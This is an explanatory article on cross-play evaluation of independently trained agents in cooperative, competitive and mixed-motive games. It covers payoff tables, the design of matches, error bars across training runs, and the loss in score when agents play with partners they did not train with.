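# Cross-play evaluation of independently trained agents in games that mix cooperation and competition

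## Games, payoffs and what a cross-play table shows

Cross-play evaluation tests how artificial agents perform alongside agents they did not train with. A researcher trains several agents separately, puts them into the same game, and records their scores in a table with one row and one column for each source of agents. The method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents that train together adapt to one another, so a good score may depend on playing with familiar agents.

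### Agents, training runs and strangers

An agent is anything that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a trained neural network that maps the agent's observations so far to a probability for each possible action. A training run is one complete training from one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. Each run produces one agent, or one group of agents that learned together. Two runs of identical code with different seeds can produce agents that behave quite differently. A training population is all the agents that a researcher trained under one condition, such as the same algorithm, reward or collection of game levels.

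An agent's self-play score is its payoff with the partners it trained with, and its cross-play score is its payoff with partners from another training run or population. "Partners" here means all the other players in the match, whether they help or compete. The focal agent is the one whose payoff appears in the table.

For two-player games in which both players receive the same reward, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give exact definitions. Suppose that run A has produced a policy A₁ for the first seat and A₂ for the second, and that run B has likewise produced B₁ and B₂. Write J(x, y) for the expected total reward when x sits first and y sits second (later rewards may count for somewhat less). Then

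- the self-play score of A is J(A₁, A₂);
- the cross-play score of A and B is ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

The second formula averages the reward over both possible ways of pairing an agent from A with an agent from B, which did not train together. Because the players share one reward, the result applies equally to A and B. This is no longer true when the players' payoffs differ.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues repeated the same training with different seeds, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. The diagonal of their table showed scores for policies trained together, and the other cells showed scores for policies from different runs. They measured proportional loss as the drop from the diagonal score to the off-diagonal score, divided by the diagonal score. Hu, Lerer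 and colleagues later used the term "cross-play" for such pairings in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They wanted agents that could coordinate with new partners at the first meeting, and they reasoned that an agent that fails with agents from other runs of the same method is unlikely to succeed with humans. The check is now fairly routine. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) includes cross-play tables for simulated drivers from five training runs, and the drivers did about as well with partners from other runs as with those they had trained with.

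*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play within one training method, where only the seeds differ, from cross-play between methods. Success within one method is easy to test, but it doesn't show how well the agents would play with partners trained differently.

### Three kinds of game

The meaning of a score depends on how the players' payoffs are related. Three small games show the possibilities. In each table, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

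In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add to zero, or to the same constant, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess and Go are the usual examples. A smaller one is matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin and the row player wins if the sides match.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-payoff game, all players always receive the same payoff. Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers in which two strangers each pull one, and both earn a point if they chose the same lever. Two levers are enough to show the problem of matching a stranger's choice.

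| Two levers | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose one training run settles on the left lever and another on the right. Each run's players score 1 in self-play. A player from the first run paired with one from the second scores 0, although neither has become less competent. "Always pull left" is a convention. It is one of several ways to coordinate, and it works only if the other players follow it too.

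In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here are from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation (3 each) to mutual defection (1 each), so their interests partly align. But each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for defecting: greed, because defecting against a cooperator pays 4 instead of 3, and fear, because cooperating with a defector pays 0 instead of 1. Other mixed-motive games contain only one of these motives. In Chicken, a player may defect out of greed but would still rather cooperate with a defector than have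 both defect. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays best, and the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make some player better off without making another worse off. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, and every outcome is Pareto-optimal because neither player can gain without the other losing. The lever game has an equilibrium at each lever, both Pareto-optimal, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal.

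The division into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games is still standard, and it is now also used to test newer kinds of model. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that process both images and text, sorts its games this way. According to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of mixed-motive test games, benchmarks have historically concentrated on purely cooperative and purely competitive games, where the theory is clean. The task is to find the best joint policy when players share a payoff, and to do as well as possible against the opponent's best reply when their payoffs are opposed. Neither approach carries over to mixed-motive games, which include supply chains, joint ventures and much of the rest of economic life.

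### Two meanings of "mixed"

The phrase "mixed cooperative and competitive" has two meanings in this literature, and a reader who confuses them will misread the tables.

For Leibo and colleagues, mixing cooperation and competition means that each player has its own payoff and can gain both by working with a partner and by taking from that same partner. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same words for games between two teams, where teammates share one payoff and the two teams' payoffs add up to zero. Every player in these games knows whom to cooperate with and whom to compete against, as in football. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, separates the two cases by treating two-team games as a form of zero-sum game and putting social dilemmas in a more general class.

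Team games have a difficulty of their own. Xu and colleagues describe a game in which each member of a team chooses 0 or 1. When everyone on both teams plays 1, a player who switches to 0 alone loses the team a point, but a team whose members all switch together gains. Everyone playing 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium for the individual players but not for the teams, and they prove that a broad class of self-play methods is likely to get stuck there when teams are large. This is a failure of coordination among teammates, none of whom is tempted to profit at another's expense.

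Four games from an experiment by McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, make the labels concrete:

- HarvestPatch is mixed-motive in the individual sense. Six players collect apples, and apples grow back only where others remain unpicked nearby. Restraint serves the group, while picking greedily serves the individual in the short term.
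- Capture the Flag is a team competition, two against two.
- Overcooked has a common payoff: two cooks prepare soup and both receive a reward for each dish delivered.
- Traffic Navigation is a coordination game for eight players, who earn individual rewards for reaching their destinations and lose reward when they collide.

The games' scores reflect this difference. In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues drew both members of a team from one population and recorded how often that team won, so the result can be read like that of any two-sided contest. In HarvestPatch, they recorded how many apples one focal agent collected when playing with five players from another population. A high score there does not necessarily mean that the agent beat anyone. The term "mixed-motive game" is best reserved for games like HarvestPatch.

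### An invented example

This example uses invented payoffs for a two-player game loosely based on HarvestPatch. Two agents harvest from one patch, which yields more over time if they leave some of it to regrow. Restrained agents always leave enough. Greedy agents take whatever they can reach. Reciprocal agents start out restrained and stay that way unless their partner begins to strip the patch. Each cell in the table shows the payoff to a focal agent from the row population when its partner is from the column population.

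| Focal agent (row) / partner (column) | Restrained | Greedy | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Greedy | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 8 | 3 | 8 |

A Greedy agent earns 10 with a Restrained partner. The Restrained agent earns 2 in the same match, and this payoff appears in a separate cell, in the Restrained row and the Greedy column. Two Greedy agents earn 3 each.

The two seats in this game are alike, so the table shows every match between different populations twice, once from each side, and a reader needs both cells to see what each agent earned. When Greedy plays Reciprocal, the Greedy agent earns 4 and the Reciprocal agent earns 3. Restrained and Reciprocal agents earn 8 each, whether they play each other or their own population. The combined payoff is 16 for two Restrained agents, 12 for Greedy against Restrained, and 6 for two Greedy agents.

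The four cells that involve only Restrained and Greedy agents form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual restraint gives each agent more than mutual greed (8 rather than 3), but an agent gets a higher payoff from greed whether its partner is restrained (10 rather than 8) or greedy (3 rather than 2). Leibo and colleagues build similar payoff tables from trained policies. They point out that in a game lasting many steps, no single action counts as cooperating. Restraint is a matter of degree and a property of a whole policy, so a researcher who calls one policy cooperative and another greedy has to choose a threshold, which the invented names here hide.

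### The same number, different meanings

In a two-player zero-sum game, a cell shows which agent is stronger, at least in that pairing. If the focal agent scores above the even mark, it has beaten its partner. It doesn't matter whether the agent played brilliantly or the partner gave the game away, since giving the game away is bad play. *Same Method, Different Task*, a 2026 paper on simulating societies with language models, calls zero-sum games "a clean diagnostic" because the players' interests conflict directly.

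In a common-payoff game, each cell measures how well two agents work together. A low score is bad for both, and neither gains at the other's expense. The score can't be used to tell which agent was at fault, and the lever example shows that possibly neither was.

A cell from a mixed-motive game can show either of these things, or neither. Greedy's 10 is the highest score in the invented table, but it depends on a partner that leaves apples standing, so it doesn't show that Greedy is the best agent. With its own kind, Greedy earns 3. The 10 might reflect skill at exploiting others or just crude grabbing alongside a generous partner, and the cell alone can't distinguish the two. Restrained's 2 is equally ambiguous, because it looks like incompetence on its own, yet the same agents earn 8 with either of the other two kinds of partner.

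Equal payoffs can also mislead. Restrained and Reciprocal agents both earn 8 with a Restrained partner, so that column doesn't distinguish them. When they play a Greedy agent, the difference appears mainly in the Greedy agent's payoff, which is 10 against a Restrained agent and only 4 against a Reciprocal one. Their own payoffs are close, at 2 for the Restrained agent and 3 for the Reciprocal one.

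The problem also arises in real data. In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues found that the highest scores went to agents with the narrowest training when they joined groups of agents with the broadest training. Those high scores alone don't show that narrow training makes better agents. To judge that, one has to separate a population's effect on its own score (its row effect) from its effect on the scores of those who play with it (its column effect). Any ranking of the populations depends on which effect is supposed to count.

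## How a cross-play table is built and how many training runs it needs

To build a cross-play table, the researcher chooses the training conditions, trains several runs under each, freezes the policies, decides which policies play in each match, picks the levels or maps to test on, plays the games and fills in the cells. Nearly every step involves a choice that changes what the numbers mean, so two tables with the same headings can measure different things.

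### From training conditions to frozen policies

A condition can also be a group size, as in some of McKee and colleagues' experiments. The researcher can attribute a difference between two rows to the condition only if everything else is kept equal, including the amount of training and tuning.

Some runs fail, and the researcher has to decide whether to include them in the table. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies, eight seeds for each of 22 implementations of one algorithm, and discarded the eleven implementations whose average self-play score fell below 5. This filter makes sense because they wanted to know whether competent agents coordinate, but their results describe only the implementations that passed it. Hu and colleagues kept every model and reported the average cross-play score both for the full grid and without its worst model. Reporting both is useful because it shows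 how much a single bad run changes the average. A rule for dropping runs is safest if the researcher fixes it in advance and applies it only to self-play scores, since dropping runs for low cross-play scores would remove the coordination failures the table is supposed to measure.

Freezing a policy means ending its training and loading the same saved weights for every match. Each cell then describes fixed policies, and the order of the matches doesn't matter. A frozen policy with memory can still adapt within a match. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents that build up a description of their teammates from what they have seen so far in the episode and act on it without changing their weights.

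In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), the partners update their policies after every episode, while the focal agent keeps its memory across episodes and has learned to steer how the partners learn. Scores from these matches depend on the number of episodes and the partners' learning rate, so they can't go in the same table as scores between frozen policies.

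### Composing the matches

In a two-player game, the main question is which agent takes which seat. Wolski and colleagues' cross-play score, defined earlier, averages over both seatings. If the seats stay fixed, an advantage of the seat can look like an advantage of the agent. For example, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) computes a gap for each partner in a pair, and in two pairings one partner's gap was larger than the other's by about 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points. But when agents of one kind played each other, the two seats differed by about 1.4 points (22.0 against 20.6). The paper therefore does not separate the asymmetries from the effect of the seats.

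With more than two players, the researcher also decides how many are focal agents and how many are partners. Placing one focal agent among five partners tests how a newcomer fares in an established group, while placing five focal agents with one partner tests how a group copes with a newcomer. Wang and colleagues use a small game to prove that these tests can give different results. In the game, three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The outside players choose 1 with probability 1/3.

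- If the researcher controls one player, every policy wins with probability 4/9, so the game can't tell a good policy from a bad one.
- If the researcher controls two players and gives both the same policy, the best they can do is still 4/9.
- If the two controlled players divide the work, one always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1, the team wins whenever the outsider chooses 0, with probability 2/3.

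The difference also appeared in trained agents, which played 25 rounds worth 3 points each. Some had been trained to be the only controlled player, and others had been trained with varying numbers of controlled players. When one agent joined two outsiders, both kinds scored about 33. When two agents joined one outsider, those trained to be the only controlled player scored 22.5, and those trained with varying numbers scored 48.9.

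Wang and colleagues test every mixture of two trained teams of M players. They pick one team from each side, take N players from the first and M − N from the second, and play 128 episodes. They repeat this for every N from 1 to M − 1 and average all the returns. This gives a single number per pair of teams but hides any dependence on N, so a researcher who expects the mixture to matter should also report the scores for each N.

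When agents are tested on levels they saw in training, a change in score between familiar and unfamiliar partners comes from the partners. On held-out levels, the partners and the surroundings are both new, so the researcher needs self-play scores on the same levels to separate the two effects. Using identical levels for all cells also prevents one row from scoring higher because its maps were easier. The choice of tasks can also bias the results. Wang and colleagues needed teammates with distinct habits, so they kept only tasks on which separately trained teams clashed noticeably and ruled out several others. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their tables overstate how badly separately trained agents cooperate in a typical task.

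### Whose payoff goes into the cell

A match produces one payoff per player, but a table cell usually holds only one number. For Greedy with Restrained in the invented example, that number could be the focal agent's 10, the partner's 2 or their sum. Lanctot and colleagues recorded the sum, which shows how well the pair did together but doesn't show which agent received more. A table of sums is symmetric if the game's seats are interchangeable.

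Khan and colleagues report both payoffs, and their results show how much this choice matters. The table gives average payoffs per episode in the Coin Game, a grid game with incentives like those of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The focal agents come from three methods for influencing a partner's learning, and the partners are simple learners that ignore that others are learning too. The last column adds the two payoffs.

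| Focal agent's method | Focal agent | Partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |

Good Shepherd ranks first of the three by the focal agent's payoff but last by the sum of both agents' payoffs. M-FOS has the lowest focal payoff, but it is the only one whose partner scores above zero. If the table listed only the focal agent's payoff, exploitation would look like success.

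### Same run, same condition, different conditions

Suppose that a researcher has three populations with five runs each. The full table, with one row and one column per run, has 225 cells, and they contain three kinds of pairing:

- 15 cells pair agents from the same run. These are self-play scores.
- 60 cells pair agents from different runs of the same condition.
- 150 cells pair agents from different conditions.

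Most published tables average these cells into blocks, which here would leave a table of three rows and three columns. This is straightforward for the blocks off the diagonal, but each block on the diagonal mixes 5 self-play cells with 20 cells that pair different runs. Suppose that in the two-lever game, three of five runs settle on the left lever and two on the right. Self-play scores are all 1, while 8 of the 20 pairings between different runs match, for an average of 0.4. The mean of the whole block is 0.52, which describes neither self-play nor play between different runs. It is better to print the two averages separately or to show every run. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) shows every run, with focal seeds as rows and partner seeds as columns, so a reader can see whether some pairs fail even when the average is respectable.

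An agent's score with an independently trained partner can depend greatly on whether that partner was trained with the same algorithm or a different one. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) named these two tests intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm cross-play. They tested 128 models from nine algorithms on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score at most 25 points together. Three of the nine algorithms illustrate the range of differences between the two tests.

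| Algorithm | Copy of itself | Same algorithm, another model | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Off-Belief Learning leads separate runs to the same policy, so its agents score as well with partners from other runs of the algorithm as they do in self-play. They lose almost all of that score when paired with agents trained by other algorithms. The intra-algorithm test alone would therefore have made them look like nearly perfect partners. By contrast, SAD agents did slightly better with agents trained by other algorithms than with agents from other SAD runs. Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's addition to SAD, trains an agent with a partner designed to vary its style. It had the best inter-algorithm score of the nine algorithms and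 one of the lowest self-play scores. Across all nine, the correlation between intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores was only 0.24.

An inter-algorithm score depends on which other algorithms are in the pool, so Lucas and Allen warn against comparing such scores across experiments. Several of their algorithms include models with different network designs, so the intra-algorithm scores for those algorithms reflect differences in architecture as well as seed.

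Wolski and colleagues tested this middle ground by checking whether agents trained with the same algorithm still cooperate when their code differs in details such as the learning-rate schedule or how the network's weights are initialized. For Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' method, these details made no visible difference. The average score was 4.89 between seeds of one implementation (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between implementations (4.75 to 4.94). This is reassuring for anyone who can vary only the seed, although the result covers one game and one training method.

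### When the two sides have different roles

In many games the players have different roles and can't swap seats, so the researcher builds a role-split table, with agents for one role in the rows and agents for another in the columns. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) matched cooperating agents trained with one algorithm against adversaries trained with another. They compared MADDPG, which lets each agent's learning process use all agents' observations and actions during training, with DDPG, in which each agent learns only from its own. In one game, three predators chase faster prey, and each cell gives the average number of times per episode that a predator touches the prey.

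| Predators (row) / prey (column) | MADDPG prey | DDPG prey |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG predators | 11.0 | 16.1 |
| DDPG predators | 10.3 | 9.4 |

Lowe and colleagues compare the two mixed cells, 16.1 and 10.3, and conclude that MADDPG predators are far more successful, but this comparison changes both the predators and the prey. With the prey held constant, MADDPG predators have a large advantage over DDPG predators against DDPG prey (16.1 to 9.4) and hardly any against MADDPG prey (11.0 to 10.3). In a second version with much faster prey, DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did (0.298 times per episode, compared with 0.202). These averages rest on three training seeds, so the smaller differences may well be noise. The safer conclusion is that MADDPG predators do very well against weak prey.

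Another of their games shows why freezing matters. Alice sends Bob a coded message, and Eve listens in and tries to read it. With Alice and Bob trained by DDPG, Bob recovered the message 92.7% of the time with a DDPG Eve and 65.3% of the time with a MADDPG Eve. As the game is described, Eve only listens, so Bob's success should have stayed about the same if the same frozen Alice and Bob had played in both conditions. Alice and Bob probably trained against different Eves or came from different runs. Either way, the conditions differed in more than which Eve was listening at test time, so the two numbers aren't strictly cross-play scores.

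### More than two players from different runs

A cross-play table for a game with n players needs n dimensions, because each player can come from a different training run. Lanctot and colleagues devised this general form to measure joint policy correlation, the loss that agents suffer when they play without their training partners. Each player has its own payoff tensor, an n-dimensional array with one entry for each of the dⁿ possible line-ups from d runs. For a four-player game and five runs numbered 0 to 4, the entry U₄[0][3][2][2] is the fourth player's expected payoff when the first player comes from run 0, the second from run 3, and the third and fourth from run 2.

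Each tensor has 5⁴ = 625 entries. Only 5 lie on the diagonal, where all four players trained together, and the other 620 mix players from different runs. In 120 of these, all four players come from different runs, and in 80, three players trained together and the fourth comes from another run. An average over all 620 combines these cases, although an agent with two partners from its own run may do much better than one with none.

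The number of line-ups grows very quickly. Lanctot and colleagues played 100 episodes per cell in their two-player tables. At that rate, the 625 line-ups would need 62,500 episodes, and a sixth run would more than double that. When n is large, Lanctot and colleagues suggest sampling a number of entries proportional to d. They also recommend reporting a separate loss for each player in asymmetric games, since a single average can hide that one role loses far more than another when playing with agents from other runs.

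### The training run is the unit of evidence

A researcher with five runs on each side has 25 cells per block and perhaps 100 episodes in each, or 2,500 games. But the question is usually about training methods, and the sample contains only five runs of each method, however many games they play. If one of the five row runs happens to be unusually good, it raises the scores in all five cells in its row.

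A simple model shows how much this matters. Let Y(i, j) be the average score of row run i with column run j, and write

Y(i, j) = μ + r(i) + c(j) + e(i, j).

Here μ is the expected score for this pair of conditions across training runs, r(i) is how much row run i's scores differ from those of a typical run of its condition, and c(j) is how much column run j raises or lowers the scores of the runs it plays with. The residual e(i, j) covers everything else, including how well the two runs happen to suit each other and the noise from playing a finite number of episodes. We assume that r(i), c(j) and e(i, j) are independent and average zero.

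The mean of the block is μ plus the averages of the three kinds of term. There are K values of r, so their average has a variance of (row variance)/K. The same goes for c. There are K² residuals, one per cell, and their average has a variance of (residual variance)/K². Hence

variance of the block mean = (row variance + column variance)/K + (residual variance)/K².

If the row variance is 4, the column variance is 4, the residual variance is 1 and K = 5, the variance of the table's mean is 8/5 + 1/25 = 1.64, and the standard error is √1.64 = 1.28. A researcher who treated the 25 cells as independent would calculate a variance of (4 + 4 + 1)/25 = 0.36 and report a standard error of 0.60, less than half the true figure. Reducing the true standard error to 0.60 would require 23 runs on each side.

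Playing more episodes barely lowers the standard error, because it reduces only the part of the residual that comes from luck within games. Even with no residual, the standard error would still be 1.26. Repeating the calculation with the same variances and other values of K shows that the mistake also grows with the size of the table. The last column is for a design that uses each run only once.

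| Runs per side (K) | Correct standard error, all K² cells | Cells wrongly treated as independent | K separate pairs, each run used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Lucas and Allen's Hanabi results treat the game as the unit of analysis. Their 128 models played 2,500 games in each of 16,384 pairings, almost 41 million games in all, and the reported standard errors are 0.02 or less. Those standard errors are appropriate for how these particular 128 models score, but they provide very little information about how a new model trained with the same algorithm would score. Off-Belief Learning, for example, contributed only five models from which to estimate that.

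Blocks on the diagonal need extra care because the same runs appear as both rows and columns. In these blocks, r(i) + c(i), the run's own advantage plus its effect on others, varies from run to run. In a common-payoff game, a capable run probably has a high value of both, which increases the uncertainty. In a game like the invented one, a run that is greedier than the others in its block may earn more and leave them less, so the two terms partly cancel.

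### Recent advice on error bars

Researchers began to say this openly in several papers from 2026. Wolski and colleagues point out that when each seed plays all the others, as is common, the results violate the independence that ordinary confidence intervals assume. They adopt a remedy from earlier work, in which each seed contributes exactly one pairing per implementation. In the table above, with K = 5, this reduces the number of pairings from 25 to 5 and raises the standard error only from 1.28 to 1.34. The five results are independent, so the textbook formula works. Wolski and colleagues also give a second reason, from their own data. Three of the eight seeds in one implementation were noticeably weak, and they would have taken part in a disproportionate number of pairings in an all-against-all design.

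Wang and colleagues had used a similar design in most of their experiments, pairing the seeds in a ring (first with second, second with third, third with first) so that the number of pairings grows in proportion to the number of seeds. Between two different algorithms, this uses every seed once on each side. But in their tests with unseen teammates, they played all possible pairings and still treated each as an independent trial, so those intervals are probably too narrow. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* also uses overlapping pairs, but warns that its intervals may be too narrow for inference beyond its own models.

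*LocusRL* (2026), which studies training interventions on language models in competitive games, also counts its evidence by training seed. Its first batch has 720 games and twelve trained models, but the paper treats this as three units because the models come from four training variants under each of three seeds. Ten cases in which two methods gave different results all came from one training seed, so they are closer to one observation than to ten.

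A researcher who has already played the full grid needn't throw most of it away. Resampling by run, a form of the bootstrap, gives an interval from all the cells:

1. Draw K row runs at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw K column runs in the same way.
3. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

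The bootstrap must draw whole rows and whole columns, since drawing single cells would again treat the cells as independent when they are not. For a block on the diagonal, the researcher draws one set of runs, uses it for both rows and columns, and leaves out the cells that pair a run with itself. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) applies a one-sided version to language-model agents, drawing seeds and then test items within each drawn seed, 10,000 times. The paper notes that three seeds allow only a handful of distinct draws, so the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is only approximately 95%. With few runs, the bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty. For a simple mean of independent runs, its standard error is on average about 18% too small with three runs and about 11% too small with five.

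### Comparing two rows

The error of a difference between blocks often matters more than the error of a single block. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Greedy agents really earn more than Reciprocal agents with Restrained partners (10 against 8 in the invented table), and the variances are again 4, 4 and 1 with five runs of each population. If each population met its own set of Restrained runs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.81. If both met the same five Restrained runs, an unusually generous partner would help both equally, so its effect would cancel and the standard error would be 1.30. The gap of 2 points is still only about one and a half standard errors. With nine runs of each population, the same gap would be two standard errors. The effect cancels only partly if an unusual partner helps one population more than the other, which is quite possible when one of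 them tries to exploit generosity.

The focal runs can also share seeds. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, proposes training both conditions from the same list of seeds and analysing the difference within each seed. With n seeds, this lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance between the two conditions' results. Sharma tested the method in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income over 22 seeds. Correlations between same-seed results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, the basic income changed the Gini index of wealth (a measure of inequality) by −0.039, with a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. In the Greedy and Reciprocal example, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 1.30 to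 0.94.

Pairing runs by seed helps only if the seed fixes something that matters in both conditions. Sharma's conditions differ by a single policy instrument, and the same seed seems to lead both to similar tax regimes. Two very different algorithms may have nothing in common except the seed, in which case pairing neither helps nor hurts on average. If their results are negatively correlated, pairing is worse than using independent seeds.

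### How many runs are enough

The number of training runs needed varies by game, but *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives a sense of scale. It trained each of its baseline methods with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured how the 95% interval changed as seeds were added. The interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed little after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with twenty, because training occasionally failed outright. Three seeds can also understate the uncertainty. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three happened to agree.

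Those scores come from agents doing tasks without partners. Cross-play scores are harder to estimate when runs settle on distinct conventions, because the scores then cluster around a few values with little in between. Wolski and colleagues saw such clusters and chose eight seeds per implementation partly for that reason, with each seed taking up to nine hours of computing. A rarer convention can still be absent from eight runs. If one run in five settles on it, it will be missing from a sample of five runs 33% of the time, from a sample of eight 17% of the time, and from a sample of twenty about 1% of the time.

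Five runs per condition are usually enough for a large gap, such as the one between 24.2 and 5.2 for Off-Belief Learning. A gap about as large as the spread between runs needs closer to ten. When computing time is limited, it is nearly always better to train another run than to play more games between the runs already in the table.

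## The gap between partners trained together and strangers

Researchers can compare self-play with cross-play by computing the drop from the self-play average to the cross-play average. A large drop suggests that the agents depend on the partners they trained with. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues expressed this drop as a single number, and researchers still use versions of it. The measure works well in some games and badly in others, including most mixed-motive games.

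### The average proportional loss

Let D be the mean of the diagonal cells and O the mean of the off-diagonal cells. The average proportional loss is

R = (D − O)/D.

If D is 20 and O is 15, the agents lose a quarter of their score when they play with strangers.

Lanctot and colleagues used it to measure joint policy correlation in three two-player grid games. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each cell held the sum of both players' returns. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, and the agent that was hit goes back to a starting position. In gathering, the agents collect apples that reappear at a fixed rate, and they can't tag each other. In pathfinding, each agent earns a point when both have reached their destinations.

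Lanctot and colleagues first trained independent learners, each of which treats the other player as part of its surroundings. They then trained agents at ten levels, with each level training against a mixture of the policies from the levels so far. The last three columns show results for this second method.

| Game and map | D | O | R | D, mixtures | O, mixtures | R, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
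| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.1% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1.5% |

The losses in the table are calculated from the averages beside them. The paper lists losses of 62.5% and 8.2% for the small3 map, which don't match its averages, but the pattern is the same with either set of figures. Independent learners lose a third of their score on the smallest laser tag map and nearly three quarters on the largest, where they see less of the map at once. Training against mixtures removes most of the loss. On the largest map, three levels of training reduced it to 24.6% and five reduced it to 15.6%, almost as low as with ten.

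In the pathfinding row, agents trained against mixtures score about 17% lower than independent learners when playing with their training partners, and about 14% lower with strangers. Their loss still improves, to slightly below zero. Because R can improve while both D and O get worse, D and O should always appear beside R.

### Why agents do worse with strangers

One cause of the gap is overfitting. An independent learner trains with only one partner, so it gets no practice responding to anything that partner never does. With a stranger, it soon reaches situations it has rarely or never seen. Training with a mixture of partners helps because the agent has to cope with several kinds of behaviour.

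The other cause is convention, as in the lever game. In mixed-motive games, agents may also disagree over how to divide the gains.

Neither cause matters much if an agent can do its part without predicting what the other will do. Lanctot and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the tiny losses in gathering and pathfinding. Whether players share a reward is a poor guide to whether there will be a gap. In pathfinding, the players' rewards are completely tied together, but each only has to walk to its own destination, and the other's route makes little difference. In laser tag, each player earns its own points, yet the loss is large.

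Hu and colleagues designed their Other-Play method to remove conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. In one version of their lever game, nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more. But strangers have no way to agree on which of the nine to pull, so if they choose among them at random, they match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 each on average. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, and two strangers who both pull it earn 0.9 each.

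To find such solutions, Other-Play trains each agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. If φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, the method looks for the pair of policies that maximizes

the average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Here J is still the expected reward, and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling. A convention such as "pull the third lever" fails under this objective because the partner's third lever is usually a different lever.

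In Hanabi, the relabelling shuffles the colours of the cards. Hu and colleagues trained twelve models with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. Each pairing played 10,000 games. The base method was SAD, and in some versions the agent also learned an auxiliary task, predicting whether its cards are playable.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
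| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89.5% |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36.0% |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 26.7% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8.3% |

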